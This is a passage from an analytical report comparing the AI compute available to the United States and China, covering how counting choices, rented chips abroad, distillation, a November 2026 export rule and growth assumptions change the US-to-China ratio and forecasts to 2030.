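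Counting chips without weighting them by speed would also understate the American lead. Banyan Hill reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of the compute. The average chip in China therefore has about half the peak performance of the average chip elsewhere.

### Changing one choice at a time

The next table starts from the ratio of 8.5 and changes a single choice in each row. Everything else stays the same.

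| Choice | United States, EFLOPS | China, EFLOPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: location, FP16, December 2025 | 13,500 | 1,590 | 8.5 |
| World total of 17.1 million H100e | 11,600 | 1,590 | 7.3 |
| Only chips already running (16 million worldwide) | 10,800 | 1,590 | 6.8 |
| ChinaTalk's count of chips in China | 13,500 | 1,796 | 7.5 |
| Add chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | 13,500 | 2,605 | 5.2 |
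| Count by owner | 14,000 | about 1,000 | 14 |
| Both figures for June 2026 | 22,800 | 2,185 | 10.4 |
| June 2026 for the United States only | 22,800 | 1,590 | 14 |
| 8-bit for the United States only | 27,100 | 1,590 | 17 |

The last two rows show the results of two easy mistakes. A world total in H100e has to be converted to exaflops, and using the H100's 8-bit rate instead of its FP16 rate doubles the American figure. A six-month mismatch in dates distorts the comparison almost as much, because the American stock grew by about 70 per cent in the first half of 2026.

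Both ways of counting are reasonable, but including rented chips in China's total lowers the ratio to 5.2, while including only owned chips raises it to 14. The row for rented chips leaves the American figure unchanged because most known rentals are in Southeast Asia. Subtracting the ones in the United States would lower the ratio slightly more.

The remaining uncertainty is about Chinese rentals and the chips inside China. ChinaTalk's count gave just over a million rented H100e, more than a third of the compute China could use. Its update, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, puts the share at about a fifth in November 2026. It also estimates that rented clusters provide about 1.2 million H100e, a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, China has access to about 6 million H100e, of which about 4.8 million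 are inside the country. This domestic figure is some 80 per cent higher than the official 2,592 EFLOPS for September.

Together with Epoch AI's share for June, this suggests that MIIT's count has fallen behind. But ChinaTalk warns that its own numbers are illustrative, and the 4.8 million figure comes from dividing one rounded estimate by another.

### Does the ratio overstate the American lead?

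Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. The best American model was ahead by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford's AI Index as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Some argue that if China can come this close with a tenth of the compute, compute can't matter as much as the ratio implies.

RAND points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training leading models, so a country with far fewer chips can still put enough of them on one project. It compares compute to factory equipment, since a firm with few production lines can make one excellent product but can't make many products or supply a large market. On this view, a shortage of compute limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. The best models' scores don't measure any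 of these.

Chinese developers also save compute through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the Institute for Progress analysis that Heffernan relays, a 16-fold advantage in training compute would put American models about 13 months ahead, but distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months. ChinaTalk points out that distilled models still need chips to serve users, so distillation narrows the training gap more than the deployment gap.

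Inference is a stronger argument, at least for the chips China had by 2025, because a count in H100e gives little weight to H20s, which suit inference well. Counting each of China's 1.5 million H20s as a full H100 would raise ChinaTalk's total for China from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million and cut the ratio to 4.4.

But the adjustment should also apply to American chips, and applying it there probably favours the United States. Worldwide inference capacity has grown faster than peak arithmetic, largely because of newer chips, and American buyers bought most of those. A full inference comparison could therefore give a higher ratio than FP16 does.

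The case for counting rented chips is the clearest. Counting them cuts the ratio from 8.5 to 5.2, and Chinese developers can use them for the same work as chips at home. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, which can get such chips only by renting or smuggling them.

That advantage now depends on American policy. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States, and it exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems. A broad reading of this exemption could exempt a lot of capacity, because ByteDance, whose main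 product is a recommendation feed, is probably the largest customer of the company behind the two biggest Johor sites.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* disputes a belief in Washington that the United States can lock in its lead in chips, cloud infrastructure and frontier models. Its argument is about how long the lead will last, so it is compatible with a ratio of 8 or 10 today. Answering it would require a forecast.

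### Does the ratio understate the American lead?

Blablová and Rahman argue that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is weak. RAND adds that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match a cluster of 100,000 B200s, and that the larger cluster would use more energy and make it harder to divide the work among the chips.

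Any FP16 total already includes the threefold difference in RAND's example, because a B200 has three times the 910C's peak rate. Only the extra losses from software, networking and breakdowns need a further adjustment. In the earlier worked example, the United States got 2.3 times as much usable training compute as China from each installed exaflop, which would raise the US-to-China ratio from 8.5 to about 20. The result is rough because the American values in that example are assumptions.

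The United States also leads in cluster size. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will grow from 81,000 H100e to 141,000 by early 2028, when it would still have about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity. Some Chinese firms rent larger clusters abroad, and the new American rule targets these clusters.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the strongest claim about the future, that Huawei couldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased its chip production a hundredfold. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce a little under 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. A hundredfold increase from anywhere near those levels would match or exceed Nvidia. The Council may have used a much lower starting point. Both sources put Huawei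 far behind Nvidia, and even by Epoch AI's estimate Huawei's output is a minor part of world supply.

### What can a forecaster extrapolate?

Growth rates that start before March 2025 are a poor basis for forecasts, because the apparent 17-fold rise from 2024 to 2025 comes mostly from the break in the official series. The official growth of 146 per cent in the year to September 2026 is also doubtful, since operators may have registered many existing chips in late 2025.

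The increases since then look steadier. The official figure rose from 1,590 EFLOPS in December 2025 to 2,592 in September 2026, or about 92 per cent a year. Reaching MIIT's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS would require growth of 44 per cent a year from the end of 2025, or 37 per cent a year from September 2026.

The table projects the official figure forward from September 2026 in four ways.

| Assumption | End of 2027, EFLOPS | End of 2030, EFLOPS |
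|---|---|---|
| Steady growth to the 2030 target | 3,800 | 9,800 |
| 407 EFLOPS more each quarter, as in the latest one | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 92% a year, the rate since December 2025 | 5,900 | 41,000 |
| 146% a year, the official rate to September 2026 | 8,000 | 119,000 |

The highest projection for 2030 is more than 12 times the lowest, so a forecast that far ahead depends mostly on the assumption behind it. A range of 3,800 to 5,900 EFLOPS is reasonable for the end of 2027. The lower half looks more likely if MIIT's count is complete, because China's chip makers are short of memory. If MIIT is behind on registering chips, the official figure could jump again even if the pace of building stays the same, so a sudden rise would not necessarily mean growth.

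The target is a poor forecast of China's future compute because planners may have set it low, as they did for 2025. It is useful mainly as evidence of how much growth officials feel safe promising.

World AI compute is growing fast, but the rate is uncertain. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Its sales data end before Nvidia booked any revenue from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Chip production may also limit growth. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes it as a binding constraint because new factories take years to build.

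If yearly sales grow 2-fold to 2.5-fold, the world stock will reach 100 to 137 million H100e by the end of 2027, or about 99,000 to 135,000 EFLOPS. China's official total would then be 3 to 6 per cent of the world's, down from 8 per cent at the end of 2025. Its share would fall even if its capacity more than tripled in those two years.

Export policy could change China's figure more than any trend. In a scenario considered by the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States exports three million H200s to China in 2026. They would add about 2,970 EFLOPS, more than the official total for September. Rented compute could change quickly too. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk estimates that, as of the end of 2028, the new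 rule delays China's frontier compute by a little more than a month for every ten percentage points of rented compute it stops. A forecast of the compute available to Chinese developers therefore needs at least two cases, with and without enforcement of the rule.

Forecasts by location are also uncertain because large projects outside both countries could change the shares. Epoch AI's cluster database lists the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi at about 20 million H100e in 2030, a very rough estimate based on its power capacity. That would be as much as the whole world's stock at the end of 2025 and twice China's target. American companies are due to help operate the campus, so it would add to the American total by use but not by location. The Federal Reserve's chart of planned clusters leaves China out because too little is known about its projects, so announced plans can't provide a comparable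 forecast for China.
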